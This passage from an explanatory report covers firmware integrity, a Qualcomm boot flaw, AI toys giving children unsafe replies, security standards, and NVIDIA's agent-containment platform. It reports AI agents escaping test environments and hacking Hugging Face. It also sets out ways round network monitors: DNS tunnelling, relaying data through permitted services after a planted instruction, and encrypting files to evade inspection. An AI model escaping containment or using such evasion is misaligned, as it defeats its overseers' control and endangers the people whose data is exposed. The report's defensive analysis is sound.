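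Hasan tested FAARM in Google Colab, an online service for running code, using ordinary software in place of the secure monitor and a file in place of the counter. Over 100 runs, checking the hash and signature took an average of 1.34 milliseconds and locking took 0.22, a total of 1.56. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds. The emulated monitor rejected all 50 tampered packages and all 50 older versions.

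These results show that the checks reject the packages they should, but they are not evidence that a monitor can lock the firmware memory on a real Mali GPU. The timings could also differ on a phone's processor. Hasan acknowledges that FAARM needs tests on physical hardware and suggests a board with Rockchip's RK3588 chip.

FAARM assumes that the attacker has no physical access, that the secure monitor has no flaws and that the vendor's signing key stays secret. It works best on chips that can write-protect the firmware memory in hardware. Hasan concedes that a software lock can't fully prevent tampering during a power cycle. An NPU whose genuine firmware lets one app read another's memory would still pass this kind of check.

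Some other designs give the GPU only part of the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites DarkneTZ and TEESlice, which run selected parts of a model in the main processor's trusted execution environment. Malicious GPU firmware can't read those parts, but it can still alter the results of the parts that run on the GPU.

### A flaw in Qualcomm's read-only code

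A flaw in the read-only code that starts secure boot can defeat every later check, including the secure monitor's. Kaspersky ICS CERT's advisory *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2026-25262, in seven series of Qualcomm chips on 20 April. These chips are used in budget phones, car control units, banking terminals, health monitors and smart-home devices. Kaspersky (2026) warned that other Qualcomm chips may also have the flaw.

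The vulnerability in Qualcomm chips is in a recovery mode that repair shops use on devices that no longer start. The technician connects the device to a computer by USB and sends it a repair program with Qualcomm's signature. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) explains that the device receives the program in pieces and that the logic for checking them is faulty. An attacker can use this fault to write any value anywhere in the device's memory. The operating system hasn't started yet, so none of its protections apply.

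The attacker needs a cable and a few minutes of physical access to the device. Kaspersky notes that this could happen in repair shops, at customs checks or in the supply chain. The advisory rates the attack as highly complex, so it is more likely to be used against chosen targets than against every phone in a repair shop.

Kaspersky told Qualcomm about the flaw in March 2025, and Qualcomm acknowledged it the next month. Qualcomm included it in its May 2026 security bulletin and promised that future chips would not have it. Chips already in use will keep the flaw permanently. Firmware updates can still fix related faults in code that runs later, which may limit what an attacker can do.

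It is less clear how long malicious code would last on a device. Kaspersky warns that it could be hard to remove and could fake a restart, but its researchers could not confirm that it survives a total power loss. Letting the battery run flat will most likely remove it. This happens fairly often with phones, but a modem in a factory may have power for years. The flaw remains after the malicious code is gone, so someone with access can repeat the attack.

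An attacker who controls a device from the moment it starts could replace a model's weights and remove the program that checks their hash, though Kaspersky did not test attacks on AI models.

### Who can change a device and who can repair it

The read-only memory in Qualcomm's chips worked as intended, since the attack didn't rewrite it, but it also prevented Qualcomm from correcting the mistake in the code. A maker can easily replace the firmware on Mali's microcontroller, but so can an attacker who controls the kernel.

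| Firmware | Who can change it | Who can repair it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature check | Anyone who controls the operating system | The maker, or a skilled owner | Attackers can install their own version |
| Read-only code | Nobody | Nobody, short of replacing the chip | A fault lasts as long as the chip |
| Signed updates | Anyone with the maker's signing key | The maker | A stolen key, or an old version with a known fault |
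| Signed updates with rollback protection | Anyone with the key, but only to a version above the minimum | The maker, with a new version | A stolen key |

Rollback protection still lets a maker undo a bad update. If version 8 breaks a camera's night vision, the maker can sign the code of version 7 again and release it as version 9.

A rough calculation shows when read-only code is the better choice. Let T be the life of a device, p the chance that someone discovers a serious fault in its code during that time, d the delay before a fix arrives, and k the chance that someone steals the signing key. If a discovery or theft is equally likely at any moment, and nobody can replace a stolen key, the average time for which a device is vulnerable is about

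read-only code: p × T/2

updatable code: p × d + k × T/2

As an invented example, suppose a device has a five-year life, a 10% chance of a fault in its boot code, a three-month delay before a fix is installed and a 1% chance that the signing key is stolen. The average time it is vulnerable is three months with read-only code and about 18 days with updatable code. If the code is so short and simple that the chance of a fault is only 0.5%, the averages are about five days and ten days, so read-only code is better. These averages don't show that a fault in read-only code affects every chip of that model at once.

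Secure boot needs some read-only code, but the calculation suggests keeping that code as small as possible and making the rest updatable. Qualcomm's read-only code checked signatures and also handled the USB recovery mode. Putting recovery there makes sense because it has to work when all the other code on the device is damaged. A maker could design the chip so that burning a fuse before sale turns the mode off, but this would block repair shops as well as attackers.

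In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Threats Converge On IoT, Industrial ICs, Physical AI*, Dana Neustadter of the chip-design company Synopsys argues for updatable security because makers can't know every threat in advance. New regulations, including in the EU, also push makers to make security updatable. The article adds that makers can put some security functions in reprogrammable circuits, which would make part of the hardware itself repairable. Those circuits would need signed updates too, or an attacker could reprogram them.

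Updates help only while the maker issues them. Once a maker stops supporting a camera, nobody without the signing key can repair its large body of firmware, though someone who had stolen the key could still change it.

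## AI toys: what product-security rules stop and what they leave

A talking toy is a cheap connected device like the doorbell camera, but most of its AI runs on remote servers. The toy records a child's voice and sends it over Wi-Fi to the maker's server, which passes the words and some instructions to a language model run by a company such as OpenAI. The toy then plays the reply as speech. In terms of f(θ, x), the toy holds neither the program f nor the weights θ, so checks on its firmware can show little more than that it records and plays sound as its maker intended.

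AI toys can fail in very different ways. The maker of the Bondu toy left children's conversations open to strangers. FoloToy's bear Kumma told testers where to look for knives, even though no one is known to have hacked it.

### Bondu's open console

In January 2026, a neighbour asked the security researcher Joseph Thacker whether the AI toys she had ordered were safe. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes what he and a colleague, Joel Margolis, found. After about half an hour, Margolis noticed the address of a web console in settings that the toy maker Bondu's site sends to every browser. Anyone with a Google account could log in to the console, because it used Google to confirm each visitor's identity but didn't check whether they worked for Bondu.

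The page was the company's main administration console. It gave access to transcripts of every conversation children had with the toy, along with the children's names and birth dates, the names of relatives, and the goals parents had set. It also showed each toy's approximate location and could restart the toy or update its firmware. A second flaw let the researchers retrieve any child's profile by guessing an identification number.

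Thacker puts the number of conversations in the tens of thousands. In a letter to the company, US Senator Margaret Hassan (2026) cites WIRED's figure of more than 50,000 transcripts and notes that Bondu markets the toy for ages three to nine. Her letter dates the discovery to 10 January 2026. Thacker's timeline gives the same day in 2025, which looks like a mistake.

Margolis e-mailed the support team and reached the chief executive through LinkedIn an hour later. Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after receiving the full report and fixed both flaws by the next day, along with a few similar ones its engineers found. According to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, the company found no evidence of misuse by anyone other than the researchers. That conclusion rests on Bondu's own logs, and Hassan asked the company to explain the basis for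 it.

Some of Bondu's design choices limited the damage. The company deleted audio recordings after a set period, and the console had no function for listening through a toy's microphone or changing its replies during a conversation. Thacker doesn't say whether the toy would have accepted firmware that Bondu had not signed. If it did, an intruder could have used the firmware function to add the ability to listen.

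Parents could have done nothing about Bondu's console, because it was on the company's servers. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man uses an AI toy company's leaky portal as an example in its public guidance, which advises households to change default passwords, install updates and keep devices' administration pages off the internet. Those steps are sensible when the page is on the device itself.

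### Kumma's unsuitable replies

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. They fully tested only three because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. They asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult topics, in both short exchanges and conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

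Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. When researchers asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and recommended getting an adult's help. It also told them where they were likely to find pills, matches and plastic bags. When running Mistral Large instead, it explained how to light a match. In long conversations about sex, it gave explicit detail and introduced topics the researchers had not raised, including role play between teachers and students.

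Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask their more persistent questions. They also describe the replies as a sample, since the toys could answer the same question differently each time. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say, but not how often a child would hear it.

The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model, refused most of the questions about dangerous objects. The Miko 3 robot, set for a five-year-old, suggested where to find matches and plastic bags but usually referred the user to a grown-up. It also retained almost nothing between prompts. Murray and colleagues think this may make the robot less engaging, but it limits how a conversation can drift. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in longer conversations, so a toy with a short memory avoids this weakness in its underlying model.

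FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys and promised to audit the safety of all its products, according to Futurism's *Bear Market*. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models and told the press that its rules forbid any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises minors. Kumma was back on sale by December. PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

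Owners could also switch Kumma to a different model through a web page. A signed report on the bear's firmware would look the same whichever model was answering, so a parent couldn't use it to check whether the bear was running the model that PIRG had tested.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026 and found improvements in Kumma and Miko 3, but the problem had appeared in other toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny both gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, PIRG's R.J. Cross says the bunny's safeguards began to fail after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the listings.

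Switching the panda off and on again did not restore its safeguards. A restart clears altered weights from a server's memory, but the panda's problem was in its stored conversation, part of the input x, which survived the restart. The toy could resume a conversation a month later, so a small child might start with the context left by an older brother.

### An imagined toy and three sets of rules

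A hypothetical talking toy owl has a microphone, a speaker and a Wi-Fi chip. Its maker runs a voice server, a phone app for parents and a web console for staff, and pays another company for the language model. The owl has two failures. Anyone with a Google account can log in to the console, and after half an hour of chat, a child can learn from the language model where to find knives.

EN 303 645, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security provisions for consumer devices and lists connected children's toys among its examples. ETSI's newer EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers AI systems of all kinds. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is binding law for almost any product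 sold in the EU that has a data connection.

| | EN 303 645 | EN 304 223 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed interfaces | Disable unused interfaces (5.6-1) | Manage the risks of superfluous functions (5.1.3-1.2) | Limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces |
| Protected, updatable software | Secure updates (5.3); secure boot, as a recommendation (5.7-1) | Security updates where possible (5.4.1-1); published hashes of shared model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Protect the integrity of programs and settings; make security updates possible |
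| Restricted communication | Encrypt traffic (5.5-1); limit connections after detected tampering, as a recommendation (5.7-2) | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems (5.1.2-6) | Control access and protect data in transit |
| Content of the model's replies | Nothing | Check logs for "desired outputs", as a recommendation (5.4.2-2) | Nothing specific |

### EN 303 645 and the device

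EN 303 645 would make the owl itself more secure. Provision 5.6-1 would require the maker to turn off a Bluetooth service left over from development, and 5.6-4 would require it to disable any debugging port that someone could reach by opening the case. Under 5.3-10, the owl would have to check that any update delivered over the network is authentic. Without an update mechanism, a fault would last as long as the toy, as it does in the read-only code in Qualcomm's chips. The owl could pass without secure boot, which the standard only recommends.

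The standard barely applies to the console, because it covers a device and its interactions with the maker's online services but excludes the services themselves. A tester could confirm that the owl encrypts every word it sends to the voice server without checking who can read the words once they arrive. The standard does require makers to publish a way to report vulnerabilities, which in Bondu's case might have saved Margolis the hour it took him to find the chief executive.

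None of the provisions covers the owl's answer about knives. The standard requires the device to validate the data it receives (5.13-1), but this is meant to stop malformed data from crashing or taking over the software. The owl's answer would count as valid data as long as the audio was well formed, even if it described the drawer where the knives are kept.

### EN 304 223 and the AI system

EN 304 223 applies to the console. Provision 5.2.2-1 requires organisations to evaluate their access controls and find suitable measures to secure their interfaces, models and data, and 5.2.1-4 requires them to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. A maker that had evaluated its access controls properly would have noticed that strangers could get into its console. The standard also requires testing before release and recommends using independent testers for security testing.

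It also limits functions in a way that a device standard doesn't. If the owl's model can interpret pictures but the owl uses only voice, provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires the developer to manage the risk of the unused ability. Under 5.1.2-6, a model that needs only the child's first name should not have permission to read the whole family profile. The requirement to publish hashes helps less here, because the owl's maker sends text to another company's service and never receives the weights it would need to hash.

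Several provisions come close to covering the answer about knives. Developers and operators have to design the system to withstand unexpected inputs (5.1.2-2), which arguably include a half-hour chat with a four-year-old. Operators also have to tell users about the system's limits and likely failures, so the owl's leaflet should warn that its safeguards weaken over time. But the provisions on evaluating outputs are about whether replies reveal the training data or give a user unintended influence over the system, and directions to the knife block do neither. The standard defines guardrails as constraints on an AI system's outputs and recommends that developers document them, but it doesn't set a level the guardrails must reach.

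Provision 5.4.2-2 comes closest to addressing what a toy says. It recommends that operators analyse their logs to ensure that models "continue to produce desired outputs" and to detect unexpected behaviour. But the maker decides which outputs are desired, and the logs of a toy that has talked about knives since its first day would show no change. To follow the recommendation, the maker would also have to keep and read children's conversations, which creates the kind of data store that Bondu exposed. The maker could instead have software flag worrying replies as they occur and delete the rest, but it would then have less evidence when a parent complains.

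### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A toy placed on the market before then is exempt from them unless its maker substantially modifies it, but the reporting duty covers older products too.

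The Act is stricter than EN 303 645 about the owl's console. It defines a product to include any remote data processing that the maker designs or commissions and that the product needs for one of its functions. The voice server clearly qualifies, and a console that manages the toys and their firmware probably does too. If so, the maker would have to protect the console from unauthorised access. The Act also lists internet-connected toys that speak or film as "important" products. Their makers can assess the toys themselves only if they fully follow recognised standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body must do it. Fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

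The maker must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It must also limit the data the toy collects. The data limit would be relevant to the Ropet Kamomo, another toy in PIRG's 2026 tests. Its camera took pictures unexpectedly even with its "Minor Mode" on, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

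A flaw like Bondu's might not have triggered a report under the September 2026 rules. The reporting duty covers a vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited. Thacker and Margolis were not malicious, and if Bondu's logs are accurate, nobody else gained access.

The Act treats a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets a stranger tamper with the owl's instructions so that it frightens a child would fit that description fairly well. But a child who asks the owl about knives and gets an answer is just using the toy, and that kind of harm is a matter for product safety rules. The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health.

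In the meantime, most of the pressure on toy makers comes from shops and AI companies' terms of use. Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes PIRG's finding that leading AI companies do little to police what paying developers build with their models. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its report.

### The UK and toys in nurseries

UK law would allow the owl to be sold with both failures. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act's security rules for consumer devices took effect in April 2024. Their three main requirements all come from EN 303 645. Makers may not use a universal default password, must publish a contact for reporting flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates.

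A version of the owl built and sold only for nurseries would fall outside even these rules, because they cover consumer products. The UK government has been working on this gap, and in May 2025 it asked for views on the security of enterprise connected devices, such as office printers, cameras and door systems. It proposed a draft code of practice based on principles from the National Cyber Security Centre and asked whether a voluntary pledge, an international standard or a new law should back it up. The code covers device security, so it would help a nursery with updates and logins but would not address what the bear says.

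Many organisations buy consumer products anyway. The Isle of Man guidance mentions schools and care settings, and advises organisations to keep a list of approved devices, disable unnecessary services and remove devices that no longer get updates.

### A file that lists the owl's permitted connections

Neither the ETSI standard nor the Act requires a toy to communicate only with named destinations. A separate internet standard, RFC 8520 (2019), defines Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), in which the maker publishes a file listing the connections a device needs and the owner's network blocks the rest. MUD works best for devices with few tasks, because a general-purpose device such as a laptop connects to too many destinations to list.

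1. When the owl joins the network, it sends a web address where its maker keeps the file.
2. A program called the MUD manager, which might run on the router, downloads the file and checks the maker's signature.
3. The manager turns the file into filtering rules for the owl.
4. The router applies the rules to each packet to or from the owl and drops any packet that no rule permits.

The owl's file, put into plain words, has three entries. Its servers' names are invented.

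| Remote end | Protocol and port | Purpose | Who may start the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| voice.owlmaker.example | TCP 443 | Encrypted speech and updates | The owl only |
| The household's name server | UDP 53 | Finding the address behind a name | The owl only |
| time.owlmaker.example | UDP 123 | Setting the clock | The owl only |

The standard permits local name lookup and time services by default, so a real file could omit those two. The language model's address isn't on the list because the maker's server contacts the model, and that connection doesn't pass through the home router.

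Now suppose that an intruder has found a fault in the owl's firmware, or that one of the two failures occurs.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A stranger on the internet tries to connect to the owl | Blocked |
| Malicious code on the owl joins an attack on a website | Blocked |
| The code sends recordings to the intruder's own server | Blocked |
| The code hides recordings in name lookups | Gets through |
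| An intruder at the maker's server sends the owl commands | Gets through |
| A stranger reads transcripts in the staff console | Never crosses the home network |
| The model tells the child where the knives are | Gets through |

The three blocked attacks are common, and stopping them is worth the small effort of writing the file, but the protection against them is incomplete. The rules identify a server by name, but the router filters by numerical address. A cloud company may use one address for many customers, so the router may also allow traffic to other customers' servers. The owl might also attack a laptop on the same Wi-Fi without its traffic passing through the filter, unless the access point enforces the rules too.

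Name lookups get through because the household's name server passes unfamiliar names on to whoever runs the domain, who could be the intruder. Sending data this way is slow because each name can carry only roughly 140 bytes of hidden data. A minute of compressed speech takes about 120,000 bytes, so the code would need more than 800 lookups to send it. Limiting the number of lookups would make this much harder, and data-centre operators use similar limits on outgoing data.

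MUD also relies on the device to give the right web address. If the owl sends it in its ordinary request for a network address, malicious code on the owl could instead send the web address of a file for a less restricted device. Putting the web address in a certificate installed at the factory prevents this. A household also needs a router that supports MUD, and few home routers do.

### Why the harmful reply arrives

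A filter of this kind decides whether to allow a packet using only its header, which contains the addresses, protocol and ports. A reply about fireflies and a reply about knives both come from voice.owlmaker.example on port 443, over a connection that the owl started, so any rule that allows one also allows the other.

Reading the contents would also be hard because the speech is encrypted, as EN 303 645 requires. The router can detect little more than the size and timing of the packets. Even if the owl's maker gave it the key, the router would need to interpret the speech and judge whether it was suitable for a four-year-old. The maker's server is a better place for that check because it has the text of each reply before turning it into sound. Miko may do something like this. Murray and colleagues cite a Google case study implying that Google's Gemini model helps provide the guardrails for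 Miko's products. A second model can also be wrong, so this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Miko now lets parents switch off the chatbot and keep the robot's preloaded games and stories, according to KERO. With the chatbot off, the child hears only material that someone could have reviewed in advance. Mattel's Hello Barbie took the same approach in 2015. It sent a child's speech to a server, which chose the most relevant reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so people could review every possible reply before the doll went on sale. A reviewed line can still be a bad answer, such as "That sounds like fun!" when a child asks about playing with matches. Reviewing the lines also did nothing to protect the child's recordings, and Mattel withdrew the doll after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

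## Network filters on a separate chip and caps on outgoing data

The maker of a talking toy can list the few network connections it needs, but an AI agent may need dozens and chooses many of its own steps. In 2026, several leading AI companies reported that their agents had left the test environments meant to contain them and reached outside systems without permission. Partly in response, NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. Its two main parts are OpenShell, software that controls what an agent can do on the machine where it runs, and Sentry, which monitors and filters the agent's traffic from a separate chip, the BlueField-4 DPU.

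NVIDIA (2026) compares agents with web pages. In the 1990s, a web page could run harmful code on a visitor's computer. Browsers became safer when their makers put each page in a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions, instead of trusting whoever wrote the page. The comparison supports enforcing rules outside the agent, but those rules are harder to write for agents. Most web pages need very little from the visitor's computer, so browser makers could write one set of rules for nearly all of them. An agent that books travel needs different permissions from one that repairs software, so someone has to work out the permissions for each.

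### What OpenShell refuses

OpenShell consists of a gateway, a supervisor and a sandbox, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. The agent runs in the sandbox and can reach the network only through the supervisor. OpenShell denies access by default and grants only the permissions the declared task requires. NVIDIA stresses that enforcement runs outside the agent's process, where the model's output can't influence it. OpenShell is therefore a mediator, like g in the first section.

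The rules can be more specific than a list of addresses. For example, a policy can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. OpenShell can also let an agent use a service without seeing the password or key, so the agent can't leak it.

An agent that is refused access can ask for more, so whatever decides on those requests becomes a new weak point. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a test in which NVIDIA had challenger agents try to get write access to a protected code repository, in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and wrongly approved one that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

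The result is a good argument for not relying on an AI reviewer alone, but it is weaker evidence about how often the whole system would fail. If the 12 sessions were independent and equally difficult, challengers with a 22% chance of success in each session would fail in all 12 about one time in 20. The challengers had only nine hours in total and a single goal, and the product's maker ran the test.

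### What the separate chip adds

OpenShell runs on the same main processor as the agent. If the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and gains administrator rights, it may be able to switch off the supervisor. In 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw of this kind in NVIDIA's own software for containers, a common kind of sandbox (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*).

Sentry is meant to keep working after such an escape. In NVIDIA's design, the agent's program runs on one of the company's Vera processors, while the model runs on separate GPU servers. A request for the agent's next step goes as follows:

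1. The agent's program sends the model a prompt with the results so far.
2. The packets leave the machine through the BlueField-4, which is on the only path to the model.
3. DOCA Tower, a gateway program on the card, checks the request against the operator's policy.
4. The card forwards the request or blocks it. If the agent has broken the rules, the card can cut it off altogether.

Administrator rights on the main processor don't give control of the card, as long as the owner has set the card to refuse orders from the server. The card also sits on the path to the model, and blocking that path stops the agent even if its program is still running, because the agent can't decide what to do next without the model. A script that the agent started earlier doesn't need the model, so it would continue until someone stopped it or the card blocked its traffic too.

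The card can have its own flaws, as the BlueField-3 bootkit research showed, and an intruder who compromised the card would control both the filter and its records.

NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent "in milliseconds" if it tries to leave its software boundary. That time matters less than how long Sentry takes to recognise a violation. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, an agent could send 12.5 MB in ten milliseconds, which is more than enough for a list of passwords but far too little for a large model's weights.

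### What the card can see

Most of an agent's traffic uses TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. NVIDIA's *TLS Offload* describes how the two ends exchange certificates and keys before encrypting everything they send. A filter without the keys can detect little more than the toy owl's router could, although it can often read the server's name in the opening message. It can't distinguish a request to read a file from a request to delete it, because both are encrypted messages to the same server.

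To inspect the contents of encrypted requests, the filter has to be an endpoint of the connection. DOCA Tower does this, according to the AI-generated summary at the top of an October article from NVIDIA (2026). The agent's encrypted connection ends at the card. The card decrypts the request, checks it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. The agent's machine normally has to accept a certificate that the operator issued for the card.

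| What the agent does | Filter without the keys | Filter that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts a server that isn't on the list | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Writes to a service it may only read | Can't tell | Blocks it |
| Puts a confidential file in a permitted message | May notice the size | Can read the file, but has to recognise it as confidential |
| Encrypts the file first, then sends it | May notice the size | Sees data it can't read |

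Decrypting traffic on the card also makes everything the agent sends, including passwords and medical records, briefly readable there. An intruder who got into the card could therefore steal more data from it than from a card that only forwarded encrypted packets.

The card can also inspect the server's memory, as NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) describes for the BlueField-3. DOCA Argus, a program on the card, reads parts of this memory without any help from the server. It reports new processes, the hashes of running programs and their libraries, and reverse shells, which are connections that a compromised machine opens to an intruder to receive commands. Sentry combines this information with the network traffic. For example, the card could refuse a request from a program whose hash isn't on the approved list. But if an agent writes a new Python script,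 the check would probably let it through, because the program running it is the ordinary Python interpreter.

To read main memory from the card, Argus needs the same kind of access that Eclypsium's demonstration exploited. An operator who uses the IOMMU to keep the card out of main memory would also block Argus. The card presumably can't read a confidential virtual machine's memory either, because that memory is encrypted. Operators may therefore have to choose between hiding a workload from the card and letting the card monitor it.

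Specialised AI models can examine the agent's messages for signs that it is drifting from its task, including misbehaviour that breaks no explicit rule. Checking each message before the card forwards it adds a delay, while checking a copy afterwards lets the first harmful message through, and the model can be wrong in either case. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, an article in the German trade publication Hardwareluxx, considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted activity. It says the answer depends on how operators configure the policies and on whether the monitoring recognises problem behaviour.

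### What NVIDIA has released

NVIDIA released OpenShell 0.1.0 as open-source software under the permissive Apache licence. Anyone can inspect the code, and developers can extend it to other makers' processors. According to NVIDIA, the project is now hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source software for data centres.

Sentry is harder to assess. In September it was a reference design, a plan for system builders to follow, and it needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). HotHardware found few details about what its promised containment involved. On 21 October, NVIDIA announced a larger package, the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which includes Sentry. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that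 it is available now. However, the small print of NVIDIA's press release says that many of the products and features it describes are still at various stages and will be offered "when-and-if-available". The release contains no results from outside testers.

The number of partners is weak evidence of how well the platform works. NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations are working with it, but their levels of commitment vary. For example, the chief executive of Scale AI said his company was using the reference design, while Biometric Update describes Scale AI as working toward an integration.

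NVIDIA has also claimed that the platform could have prevented one of the 2026 breaches, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) quotes Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, as saying that "from what we know" it could have done so if AI companies had been using it to evaluate models early on. This is an untested claim by the vendor. A fair test would put similar agents in a similar environment, with a policy written by someone who didn't know what the agents were going to try, because a policy written after the event can always forbid what happened.

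### Choosing the policy

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" in ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026), but asked what a good security policy would be. He said that an agent needs access to real resources to be useful, and that it is difficult to give it only the minimum.

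For example, a hypothetical clinic might use an agent to translate letters to patients and book their follow-up appointments. The clinic permits only the three entries on its allow-list.

| Permitted service | Why the agent needs it | What else the service can do |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's records | Reading letters and contact details | Nothing outside the clinic |
| A translation website | Translating letters | Fetch and translate any public web page |
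| An online calendar | Booking appointments | E-mail an invitation, with a message, to any address |

Suppose a patient's letter contains a planted instruction, and the model follows it. The agent asks the translation website to fetch a page from a server that isn't on the list. The filter forwards the request because both the request and the website are permitted. The website then contacts the forbidden server, and the page's address can carry a few lines of a medical record. The agent could also use the calendar to send those lines to a stranger in an invitation.

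These are confused deputy attacks, like the one in which an app uses a phone's neural processor to read another app's memory. If A is the set of permitted services and F(s) is everything that service s will contact on request, the agent can reach

A ∪ F(s₁) ∪ F(s₂) ∪ …

and more if those destinations also relay requests. The clinic's list has three entries, but the agent can reach the whole public web and anyone with an e-mail address.

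The clinic can narrow the rules if its filter can read the requests. It could permit the website's functions for translating text but not for fetching pages, and allow calendar invitations only to the address in the patient's record. The translation company would still receive the letters, so the clinic has to trust it with them. Someone at the clinic also has to know that these functions exist and check again whenever one of the companies adds a feature. Rules that are too strict can also block legitimate requests. For example, a patient who wants the invitation sent to her daughter, who drives her to appointments, will have to telephone.

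According to Boitano, developers can use OpenShell to prove formally that an agent has exactly the permissions its job requires. HotHardware describes the tool that does this as a prover based on formal logic. A prover can show that a policy never permits writing to the clinic's records, which is useful because people often misread long policies. But the policy must be compared with a precise statement of the job, and the prover can account for F(s) only if someone has described what each service does.

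Part of the problem is knowing whom the agent is acting for. IBM has connected its Agent Identity software to OpenShell, and the software can record the person as the subject of a request and the agent as the actor. A service could then refuse a request that the person isn't allowed to make, a check that a confused deputy omits. This check wouldn't help the clinic, because the receptionist who started the agent is allowed to read the letter and book appointments.

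NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks AI safety, including the danger of rogue agents, is an engineering problem that software developers can address. He also thinks each company should make sure its own models are safe to release, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a coordinated slowdown. NVIDIA would lose sales in a slowdown, and it sells both the processors that run agents and the cards that enforce limits on them. Huang is largely right about enforcement, since engineers have long worked on problems like keeping an agent away from a server it has no permission to reach. But the clinic's difficulty is deciding what its agent should be allowed to do, which better chips don't solve. Fernandes wants systems that limit the damage when a model misbehaves, but also wants AI companies to keep working on how the models themselves behave.

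### Capping the amount of data

A different kind of filter ignores what leaves a building and where it is going, and limits only how much. This is a poor defence for most secrets. At one megabit a second, a 100 KB file of passwords takes less than a second to send. But a large model's weights are an unusually big secret. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time to send S bits at r bits a second is

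t = S / r

which gives the following times for one terabyte:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | About 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days |

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published by Anthropic in May 2025, describes the stricter safeguards the company introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had set preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the secure environments that hold its model weights. Unusual traffic could reveal a theft in progress, and the security systems could then block it. The company expected eventually to lower the limits enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed, even after breaking into much of its systems. It did not publish the actual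 limits.

The cap mainly buys time for other defences. If the security team has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of getting everything out unnoticed in t days is

0.95ᵗ

which is below 1% for 93 days. With no cap and a fast connection, the thief is finished in minutes, and the same team has almost no chance. A thief can shorten the time by shrinking the weights first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the file and usually makes the model only a little worse, so 93 days becomes 46.

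The cap has to apply to the combined traffic from all exits, including any network ports on the management controllers. If 1,000 servers each have a separate limit of one megabit a second and each sends a different part of a one-terabyte file, the whole file can leave in 2.2 hours. An intruder on the server shouldn't be able to reconfigure the device that enforces the cap, so a DPU or a separate firewall is better for this than the server's own operating system. A network cap doesn't stop an employee from carrying the data out on a disk.

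### Why the cap can't be very low

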